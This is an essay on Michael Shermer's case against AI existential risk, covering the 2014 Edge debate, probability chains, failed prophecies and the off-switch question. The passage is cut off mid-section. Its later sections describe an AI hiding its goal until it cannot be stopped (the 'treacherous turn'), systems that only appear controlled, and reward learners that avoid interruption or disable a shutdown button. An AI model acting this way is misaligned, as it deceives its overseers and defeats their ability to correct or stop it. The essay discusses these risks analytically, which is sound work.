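# Michael Shermer's reply in Edge's "The Myth of AI" discussion and his case against AI doom

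## The 2014 Edge discussion and Shermer's comment

Michael Shermer is an American science writer and the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, a magazine devoted to testing extraordinary claims against the evidence. According to Edge's biography, *Michael Shermer*, he has also written a monthly column for *Scientific American* and books such as *Why People Believe Weird Things*. Since the mid-2010s he has argued in columns, essays and interviews that advanced artificial intelligence is unlikely to threaten human survival.

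Shermer made an early argument against AI doom in a discussion on Edge, the website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes talks and essays by scientists and writers. The discussion began with Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth of AI*, which Edge published on 14 November 2014. Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had written for years against what he sees as the cult of computing. Brockman invited responses, and eighteen people replied, including Shermer. Edge calls such invited comments the Reality Club.

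### What set off the exchange

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had just published *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every intellectual task, and Bostrom asks whether such machines would save people or destroy them. He treats this as a question of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. By this definition, a war that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Shermer uses "existential" more loosely in a 2017 essay for *Skeptic*, to mean a threat to the survival of a country, a civilization or the species, and his examples range from thermonuclear war to ISIS and Vladimir Putin. Many things could end a country without coming near to ending humanity, so which past warnings belong in the same class as Bostrom's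 depends on the definition used.

The best-known illustration of Bostrom's worry is the paperclip maximizer, which Shermer retold in a 2023 article for *Skeptic*. Someone builds a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. When it runs out of raw material, it uses whatever other atoms are nearby, including those in human bodies. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories and then starts on the rest of space. In the story, a harmless-sounding goal and great ability are enough to make the machine dangerous when people are in its way, even if it hates no one and isn't conscious. Shermer adds in passing that the machine apparently has no off switch.

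Famous readers spread the worry to a wider public. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, the online version of a later column by Shermer, quotes that remark at its opening. Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, but his much-quoted line to the BBC, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", dates from December 2014, a few weeks after the Edge talk, so it cannot have prompted the talk. According to Brockman, Lanier was thinking of press coverage of the two men, and Brockman cites a CNBC report of 21 June.

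Lanier visited Brockman in San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption. As he was leaving, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived with news of a forthcoming article on weapons that choose their own targets, which ran on the front page on 12 November. Brockman mentions both in his introduction and recalls two older warnings, Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* article and a book by the cosmologist Martin Rees. He asks for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's talk or the wider subject. The limit left room for a position and perhaps two reasons, but little for examining Bostrom's book, which some commenters had probably not had time to read.

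### Lanier's argument

Lanier calls the warnings of Musk and Hawking a clumsy way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going. He argues that AI is probably more dangerous as "a fake thing" than it would be as a real one. He considers programs that recognize faces or classify patterns useful, and he had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for that purpose. He objects to the story that people in the technology industry tell about such programs, that they are the first stages of a new kind of life that will surpass its makers and take over from them.

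Lanier finds that story religious in structure. It has an end of days, when machines overtake people, followed by a supremely powerful being whom everyone else must hold in awe. Many of the people who tell it have rejected traditional religion, and Lanier thinks they have rebuilt its superstitions in technical language. Enthusiasts who would hand the planet to the computers and alarmists who would stop them both accept this premise.

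Most of Lanier's talk concerns the harm that the myth of AI does now. One harm is the "AI winter", the slump in funding and careers that follows each round of overpromising. Another is that people defer to software they believe to be intelligent. Lanier suggests that Netflix's recommendation engine distracted users from how few films the service had to stream in 2014. The problem is worse when a system learns from choices it has influenced. Unless it can also observe people who have never seen its suggestions, nobody can tell whether it is measuring what users like or manipulating them. Lanier expects these problems to cause a "rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil.

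Lanier's main economic example is machine translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s, a group at IBM and others succeeded by gathering a very large stock of texts that people had already translated and matching new sentences against it phrase by phrase. The result is rough but usable, and Lanier is glad to have it. But the examples come from millions of human translators, and the services must collect new ones every day because news and slang change. The translators receive nothing for this, while their ordinary pay and prospects decline. Lanier distinguishes them from the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody wanted once cars arrived, because translation services still depend on translators' work. He argues that imagining a freestanding artificial mind makes it easy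 to overlook that this work is unpaid, and he compares the arrangement to a priesthood that collects offerings on behalf of a god.

Lanier reaches the question of survival only near the end, with a thought experiment. Suppose someone designs a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one version, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them and kill people at random. In the other, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier says it makes very little difference which happens, because the harm comes from the actuator, the engineer's word for the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argues that society has to find a way to keep such devices from spreading, and that talk of rogue algorithms lets the technology industry avoid this awkward political task.

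This is a good argument for controlling drones but a weaker one against Bostrom. The controller makes no difference because Lanier has the same drones do the same things in both versions. Bostrom is concerned about a controller that could do what teenagers cannot, such as design better devices or get round each countermeasure as it appears. Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar objection on 18 November in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. In a footnote he likens Lanier's view to the claim that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier also sets the algorithm aside because none was good enough to run such a campaign "for the time being", but that judgment applies only to the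 software of 2014.

Lanier also does not hold that human-level machines are impossible. The blog essay *is ai a myth* (Utopia or Dystopia, 30 November 2014) compares his talk with other sceptical pieces from that autumn, including ones by the philosopher John Searle and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, and finds no such claim in any of them. Lanier had told *Vanity Fair* that humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. The essay interprets these sceptics as disputing how people describe present systems and saying little about humanity's long-term survival. That seems right for most of Lanier's talk.

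### Shermer's comment and the others

A search for the text of Shermer's comment found no copy, and the replies it did find from that month do not quote it. One reader who followed the discussion at the time grouped Shermer with the psychologist Steven Pinker as people who had dismissed the risk too quickly. This indicates which side Shermer took but not his reasons. His later essays show what he thought when he wrote them, but it would be guesswork to assume that his 2014 comment made the same arguments.

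Shermer discussed AI in an interview the following winter. Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype than High Tech* summarizes the interview, apparently from a podcast that Emerj (2015), a company that covers AI for business readers, dated 1 February 2015. Shermer calls himself an AI optimist, says that the pessimists have no good arguments, and attributes the fear of AI "turning evil" to science fiction. He expects people to remain in control.

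The interview has one theme in common with the talk, since Shermer also traces bad predictions about technology to religion. As a psychological explanation, he adds that clever, educated people are better than others at finding evidence for what they already want to believe, and that they argue as lawyers do for a client. His examples are immortality and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which are both hopes. Wishful thinking explains a belief in living forever rather well, but it is less obvious how it would explain a belief that everyone is going to die. Shermer offers little explanation for that belief in the interview beyond the remark about science fiction.

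Otherwise, the two men make different arguments. Lanier doubts that "AI" is a sound concept and thinks talk about it is already doing harm. Shermer accepts the concept, expects the technology to keep improving, and doubts the forecast of doom. Someone could accept everything Lanier says about unpaid translators and still fear superintelligence, or share Shermer's confidence about survival and see nothing wrong with how Netflix recommends films. They also disagree on policy. Lanier wants society to act before dangerous devices spread, whereas Shermer would keep improving the systems and evaluate them along the way before anyone passes restrictive laws out of fear.

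Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, answered Lanier's complaint about the word more directly than the other contributors. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, the version of his comment on his site The Technium, Kelly observes that people reserve the name "AI" for whatever machines cannot yet do. Once a program works, they call it machine learning or something else. He concludes that AI will always remain a myth in the cultural sense, even when everybody uses it all day, and this does not alarm him. In the rest of the comment, he argues against the fear of runaway machines. Pinker argued that intelligence does not come with a wish to dominate. The physicist Lee Smolin could find nothing behind the warnings except an extrapolation from Moore's law, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the relevant advances might be centuries away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,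 replied to the sceptics later in the month.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think*, took a middle position. In a paragraph that MIRI reproduces as the one Muehlhauser most agreed with, she accepts Bostrom's view that the benefits and the perils are equally real. She focuses on deciding what smart machines should and should not do, for instance in caring for frail old people or choosing whom to kill on a battlefield. She expects this work to be slow, to need lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and to produce only provisional answers. She adds that the main American association of AI researchers had been holding panels on such questions for five years. In an Edge essay a few weeks later, *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) recalls half a century in which people had declared AI impossible, a joke, and the destroyer of the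 human race. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan is sometimes placed in the middle with her, but this is unconfirmed because the search that failed to find Shermer's comment did not find his either.

No known reply from 2014 names Shermer. Muehlhauser answers Smolin, Pinker and Kelly, with the footnote on Lanier, but does not address Shermer. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a list begun the next summer, includes an answer to Shermer by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. It appears under the label "malevolence confusion", meaning the mistake of supposing that the worry is about evil machines. The list does not identify the text Häggström was answering, and Muehlhauser kept adding entries for years, so Shermer may have written that text after the Edge discussion. Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on existential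 risk, answered Shermer's *Skeptic* essay in October 2017. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) called the essay's argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas".

### Shermer's texts in order

Shermer set out his case most compactly in "Apocalypse AI", a 2017 column for *Scientific American*. Some references date the column to 2015, but the text from that year is a separate essay for Edge. The column quotes Pinker's answer to Edge's annual question for 2015.

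- January 2012: "In the Year 9595", a column. Readers who commented on the piece by Shermer (2012) took it as an attack on the singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence outruns human understanding.
- November 2014: the Reality Club comment on Lanier's talk.
- January 2015: an essay for Edge's annual question, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?", which drew nearly 200 answers according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. A summary by Unearned Wisdom, a site of book digests, gives its theme as "protopia", Kelly's word for a future that gets slightly better each year.
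- March 2017: the column, which Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, dates to that month on his own website. It was online earlier, since Edge posted a notice of Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, the same text under its web title, on 15 February.
- 2017: the longer essay in *Skeptic* that Torres answered. The magazine's newsletter, Skeptic (2017), also carried Shermer on the question of existential threat on 8 March.
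- 2023: further articles, among them the one in *Skeptic* that retells the paperclip story.

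## Is doom improbable? The chain of ifs and the record of failed prophecies

Shermer's first argument in "Apocalypse AI" is about probability. He writes in the Scientific American column that every doomsday scenario needs a long run of conditions, and that a failure at any point would call off the apocalypse. His example comes from Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol. Three months before Lanier's talk appeared, Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, told readers of the *Guardian* that people who expect ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity are wrong. In the passage that Shermer quotes, trouble requires five things:

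1. People build an AI equal to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself into a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

In a passage that contains no figures, Winfield concludes that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Shermer used the passage again in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which retells the paperclip story.

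### What the multiplication shows

If each of the five conditions has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 80% each it is about 33%, at 87% about 50%, and at 90% about 59%. So the number of ifs alone does not make doom improbable. Someone arguing that doom is improbable has to show that at least one of the conditions is unlikely.

The multiplication also works only if each figure is the chance of a condition being met given that all the earlier ones have been. Suppose a sceptic gives self-improvement, the third condition, a low chance mainly because human-level machines, the first condition, seem so far off. Most of that doubt should disappear once the sceptic grants human-level machines for the sake of argument, so applying it again at the third condition counts it twice. A reader named Simon made a similar point in the comments on Shermer's website. He thought the first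 two conditions were effectively one, since it would be hard to hide from a human-level AI how it works. If he is right, merging them raises the result from 3% to 6%.

Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, supplied the standard example of this mistake. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes how in August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, thinks Silver never considered what the world would be like if Trump kept winning. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman,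 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's rule, which is to assume at each stage that every prior stage went through.

Yudkowsky goes further and advises against the method altogether, because anyone can make any event look unlikely by cutting it into enough stages. This advice seems too strong. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. One surprising candidate doesn't show that forecasters should stop breaking problems down.

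Winfield's list also describes only one route to disaster, in which a machine studies itself and then rewrites itself, and better figures would not fix that. If human engineers built the superintelligence, disaster could follow even if the second and third conditions both failed. The chance of doom is the chance that at least one route leads to it, so it must be at least as high as the chance of Winfield's route.

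Alarmists can misuse this point as easily as sceptics can misuse the chain of ifs. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, listing many alternative routes and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a combined probability of about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the combined probability is under 10%.

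### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did the calculation that Shermer left out. His report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), broke one version of the worry into six steps and gave each a probability. This version does not require a machine that rewrites itself or one that surpasses people at everything.

| By 2070 | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
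|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power is good for, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
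| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Winfield would presumably call 5% improbable, while Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly substantive". They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to worry, so part of the dispute is about how to respond to a small probability.

Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also warns that people find it hard to imagine the earlier steps as already true, and that adding steps tends to lower the estimate. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits.

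Carlsmith's estimate doubled in thirteen months, so it is not stable, as he had said himself. But instability is a problem for confident sceptics too. Carlsmith points out that a person who gives doom a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever give it 2%, and less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%, because anyone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. Anyone as dismissive as Shermer therefore has to be very sure that no future evidence will change their mind.

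The chain argument is stronger against the view that doom is nearly certain. In a 2023 article for *Time*, which *Skeptic* quotes, Yudkowsky called the death of everyone on Earth the "obvious thing that would happen" if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under current conditions. With six steps like Carlsmith's, each step would need a probability of about 96% for the total to reach even 80%. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) objects to estimates that high, partly because long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts ought to make people less certain. He still considers the risk important.

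But a pessimist can apply the same reasoning to survival. Perhaps survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right: researchers must learn to control such systems, every developer must use what they learn, and nobody can get careless later. Multiplying the probabilities then makes survival look improbable. Whether the arithmetic favours doom or survival depends on which outcome someone breaks into steps, and that choice usually reflects what they already consider the normal course of events.

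### What a small chance calls for

The usual reply to Winfield's "improbable" is that the stakes are enormous. Simon, a commenter on Shermer's website, argued that even an improbable disaster on this scale justifies spending some money to give future AI goals that match ours. This reasoning multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, so a 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive would equal 400 million deaths on average. Another commenter, Bill Pennock, answered that safeguards were cheap and the danger very low, and that public warnings might persuade people not to pursue AI at all. Simon, Pennock and Shermer all accept spending on safeguards, and Shermer wants fail-safe systems. They disagree about whether to raise alarm and slow the work down.

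Dylan Evans (2015) attacked the stakes reply in *The Great AI Swindle*, from the same set of Edge essays as Shermer's. He grants that superintelligent machines may pose some danger but thinks other risks are more probable and more pressing. He calls the stakes reply a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. However little Pascal trusts him, some reward is large enough to make the bet seem worthwhile, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Evans says that people who worry about AI reason the same way when they count billions of imaginary future people, each living for billions of years. With numbers that large, any chance of disaster, however tiny, seems to justify the expense.

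This is a sound objection to some arguments for AI safety. The mugging works because the probability is minute and the mugger can name any reward he likes. Carlsmith's estimate has neither feature. People insure their houses against fires much less likely than 5%, and the figure of 400 million counts only people already born. The objection applies again when someone estimates what a particular donation would achieve. A donor might believe that a gift lowers the risk by one part in ten million, which would save 800 lives on average, but nobody could check whether the true effect is a thousandth of that or zero. There is no accepted theory of how small a probability must be before people may ignore it.

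Evans also argues that the warnings flatter those who give them and bring them funding from rich benefactors. That may be a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about machines. People can also have a financial reason to play down the risk. Carlsmith published his double-digit figure as he joined Anthropic, a company that builds the technology, and planned for the time being to accept shares that could lose value if governments restrained it.

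Winfield gave his own answer a few weeks after his first article, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asks readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within a century. A list of nightmares about its misuse might convince them to stop all such research and forget climate change. He argues that a vivid story about consequences can distract people from asking whether the events behind it will happen at all. The comparison is unfair to AI because known physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, whereas the human brain proves that matter can think at a human level, and several companies are now trying to build machines that think better.

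In Skeptic, Shermer discusses the stakes in terms of the precautionary principle, which he takes to be the rule that sceptics must prove a possible threat harmless. He objects that nobody can prove that no harm will come, that the warnings cause needless anxiety, and that a pause would delay medicines and other benefits. The first objection is a good reason to reject the rule as he states it, but we can weigh the chance of a loss against its size without proving that it won't happen. The harm from delay belongs in the same calculation. Whether it outweighs the risk depends on how large the risk is and how much a pause would reduce it, and Shermer estimates neither. Carlsmith, by contrast, writes that the benefits do not currently justify any company, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence with today's understanding of how to do so safely.

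The probability estimates may be the weakest part of the stakes reply. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of AI doom are guesses. They cite a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, in which the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave it 0.38%. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't settle who is right, because scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate the chance of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

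They conclude that governments should not base costly policies on such figures. But calling doom "improbable" is also an estimate, and it has no better foundation than a figure of 5%.

### The record of failed prophecies

Shermer's closing argument, that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate", seems stronger. Many people have predicted the end of the world with complete conviction, and all of them were wrong. This supports some caution about prophets, since their conviction is very weak evidence that they are right.

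The record of failed prophecies is much weaker as evidence about survival, because nobody would be alive to record a successful prediction of extinction. If a hundred civilisations each faced a 50% chance of extinction, about fifty would survive, and historians in each of those would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed. They would find the same thing if the chance had been one in a million, so they can't infer the size of the risk from the record.

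This objection applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. The fall of a country, which counts as "existential" in Shermer's looser sense, leaves survivors who can check whether anyone predicted it. In that sense, his count of zero is wrong. Demosthenes spent years warning the Athenians that Philip of Macedon would end their independence, and in 338 BC Philip defeated them and ended it.

The result also depends on which predictions are grouped together. Shermer (2017), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, opens with a list of earlier warnings that includes overpopulation, asteroid strikes, biological weapons, nanotechnology, global warming and Donald Trump. Few of these are failed prophecies. Astronomers who warn of asteroids can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, and the lack of such an impact this century does not refute them. People who warn of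 nuclear war say that it could happen, and their warnings may have helped to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate the odds. They direct this argument at people who forecast doom, but it applies equally to a forecast of safety based on failed prophecies. Using the extinction of animal species as the reference class would give a much higher estimate of the risk.

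Even a fair list of failed predictions would not bring the chance of doom down to zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next prediction comes true after *n* have failed as 1 in *n* + 2, if one began with no idea of the odds and the cases are alike. Shermer's list has thirteen entries, counting Putin and Trump separately. Treating all thirteen as failures gives 1 in 15, or about 7%, which is slightly more than Carlsmith's original estimate. Several hundred failed religious prophecies would give a fraction of 1%, but using them assumes that a computer scientist's warning about AI resembles a preacher's warning about Judgement Day.

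The best defence of Shermer is that the record is evidence about a style of reasoning. Many prophets of doom also predicted earlier events that survivors could check. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. The objection about missing witnesses does not apply to failures like that, and they suggest that intelligent people who reach a prediction of catastrophe through a plausible argument usually go wrong somewhere, often at a point they had not thought to examine. Carlsmith concedes that he has a sense that visions of the future "of this type" will generally be wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI with already share his concern. Sempere adds that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on.

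This is a good reason to start from a low estimate and to distrust anyone who claims to be certain of doom. But it is no reason to keep that estimate once there is evidence about the machines themselves. Shermer also concludes that people have "plenty of time" to build fail-safe systems. Failed prophecies can't show that, and he relies instead on a separate claim that AI develops gradually.

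## Is there time to notice and switch it off? Gradual progress and the off switch

In "Apocalypse AI" Shermer argues that AI has developed "much slower than predicted", which gives people time to add checks at each stage. The Scientific American column supports this with examples from the industry. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had answered Musk and Hawking by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought people would then turn the computers off. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had worked on a "big red button" for stopping a machine. Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

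The argument holds only if progress is slow and people recognize the danger while they can still act, are willing to stop a machine that may be making them money, and have a switch that works.

### From "centuries away" to "time enough"

As early as January 2012, Shermer wrote that machines were centuries away from matching human intelligence, in *In the Year 9595*, a Scientific American column about a conference on the singularity. He joked that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". The joke implies that the predicted date keeps moving back, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast the conference was discussing, had kept to the date of 2045 that he gave in his 2005 book.

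Shermer's serious reason for expecting slow progress was how little anyone knew about the brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had pointed out that researchers had the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system and still had no idea how the worm "thinks", so programming a human mind seemed hopeless. Engineers have since got round this by training large networks on data rather than designing the solutions themselves. In Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, an August 2026 episode of Shermer's podcast, the writer Robert Wright compares this to evolution, which produced brains without any understanding of how they work. Ignorance about the brain was therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress. But engineers don't fully understand the networks they train either, which makes dangers harder to notice.

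In his January 2015 essay for Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Shermer gives no dates. He argues from the usual pattern of technology, which he calls protopian, Kelly's word for slight improvement each year. His example is the car. Every car he has owned since his first, a 1966 Ford Mustang, has been a little smarter and safer. People in the 1950s imagined a jump to flying cars, but over the following decades they got air bags, navigation systems and hybrid engines. He had just replaced a 2010 Ford Flex with the 2014 version, which looked almost the same but had dozens of small improvements inside. He expects AI to improve in the same way and to keep serving people as they wish.

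In July 2024 Skeptic published the article in which Shermer retells the paperclip story and restates this argument. By then ChatGPT had been released and an open letter had asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Shermer says there is "time enough to see it coming", and that if a machine developed an unforeseen motive, people could reprogram it before it got out of control. He no longer says that AI is behind schedule. He also wrote in 2015 that technologies have "rarely, if ever" led to utopia or dystopia, but in 2024 he strengthened this historical claim to "never".

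One story in the 2024 article counts against Shermer's argument. Kelly had gone through old magazines to see what people expected of the Web, and found that most of them, including himself to some extent, expected better television. They didn't foresee that users would make most of the content. If the Web also grew in small steps, people can watch every step of a technology's development without seeing where it is going.

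Shermer has continued to discuss the subject on his podcast. In the August 2026 episode he pressed Wright, who thinks AI may be moving much faster than most people realize, on whether human extinction was a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview published on 27 November, Shermer (2026) introduces Pinker as someone who thinks the arguments of worried AI builders need much more scrutiny. The title suggests that Shermer still holds his old view, though it may only advertise his guest's. No known statement in his own words from 2025 or 2026 repeats or withdraws his claim about time, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind.

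### Gradual progress can be fast

In 2017 Shermer had good reason to say that AI was behind schedule. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had written in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Brooks and Smolin had shared Shermer's doubts about the pace of progress in the 2014 Edge discussion. Smolin saw no basis for the warnings except Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

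MIRI replied that its case didn't depend on exponential progress or on human-level AI arriving soon. Muehlhauser wrote that some parts of AI had advanced quickly and others had not, and that most, unlike computer chess, had no good measure of progress to plot. He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later years than the scientists did. They wanted safety work to begin anyway, because they expected the problem to be harder than managing climate change and to need several decades of preparation.

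That is also an answer to Ng. Whether it is too early to work on a problem depends on both how far away the problem is and how long the solution takes. If preparation takes thirty years, people can wait ten years when the danger is forty years off, but they are already late when it is twenty years off.

Like Shermer, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, expected progress to take time. In the Edge collection that contains Shermer's essay, they wrote that human-level AI was not imminent and would take "a generation of talented researchers". They added that this would give the field time to work on safety and ethics.

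AI has since moved faster than most of these people expected. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. A rise of 66 points in 22 months is hard to call slow, though the comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat because the later model could use tools and the exam's makers had thrown out questions that earlier models could answer.

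Other milestones were also reached quickly. Marc Defant, a geologist, argued in Skeptic's *Is AI a Threat?* (2024) that a pause in research should at least wait until machines pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He said none had ever passed. Within a year, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. In the 2015 Edge collection, the science writer Clifford Pickover imagined people whose minds had merged with machines solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

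This record is consistent with protopia, since companies released new models every few months and each was usually somewhat better than the last. But Shermer treats gradual progress as though it were slow, and small steps give people time to respond only if they are far enough apart.

Torres argued in 2017 that we should expect the gaps to shrink because AIs, unlike cars, can build better versions of themselves. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the result could be an "intelligence explosion". For example, if the first new generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waits are 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and so on, and their total never exceeds four years. If the first wait is *T* and each later wait is *r* times the one before, the total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1, progress is steady. If the remaining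 problems get harder faster than the researchers improve, *r* is above 1 and progress slows down.

So the feedback that Torres describes does not guarantee an explosion. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and progress was rapid but steady enough for people to keep up. AI research also needs chips and experiments, which a smarter researcher can't always speed up. Still, AI now helps build its successors. Defant quotes a Microsoft team's remark that GPT-4 "could potentially be hired as a software engineer". By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Cars don't help build their successors this way, so the history of the Ford Flex is a poor guide to the future of AI.

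### Noticing in time

Schmidt assumed that people would notice a machine getting out of control. In a footnote to his 2014 reply, Muehlhauser says that even much simpler software, in the form of automated trading programs, nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital "faster than any human could react".

Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to stop the faulty trades on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as a warning. Once the trades began, staff didn't understand what was happening. They tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. Knight lost more than $460 million.

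Bostrom worries about a machine that, unlike Knight's software, hides its real goal. It behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and pursues that goal once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". In Skeptic, Shermer answers that the turn will come with "road signs" and enough time to intervene, but he does not say what the signs would be. A safe machine and a treacherous one would both behave well in tests, so people could not tell from good behaviour which one they had.

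Gradual progress does help Shermer's case here. A machine only slightly better at deception than earlier ones would probably get caught sometimes, which would warn people. But this works only if some machines try deception before they are good at it, and developers treat the failures as evidence about later systems. If developers just train each machine until they stop catching it deceiving them, they may end up with one that deceives them more skilfully.

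People who notice a danger may also choose to carry on. As an example of measured caution, Shermer recommends a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They warn that competition could push companies and countries to rush development and hand control to AI systems, and they discuss AIs that appear to be under control when they are not. Both warnings weaken Schmidt's reassurance, and Shermer quotes them without saying how they fit with his own reassurance.

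### What the "big red button" does

Shermer describes DeepMind's button as something to push during an attempted AI takeover. Gary Baney, a reader who commented on Shermer's website, asked whether a machine built to keep itself running might recognize such a button and disable it. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, the researchers behind the idea, had started from a similar worry. They noted in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that a machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its rewards, for example by disabling the button.

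They illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then someone has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. Suppose carrying earns 1 point, sorting 0.6, and rain interrupts half of the trips before the robot earns anything. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody meant to teach it that.

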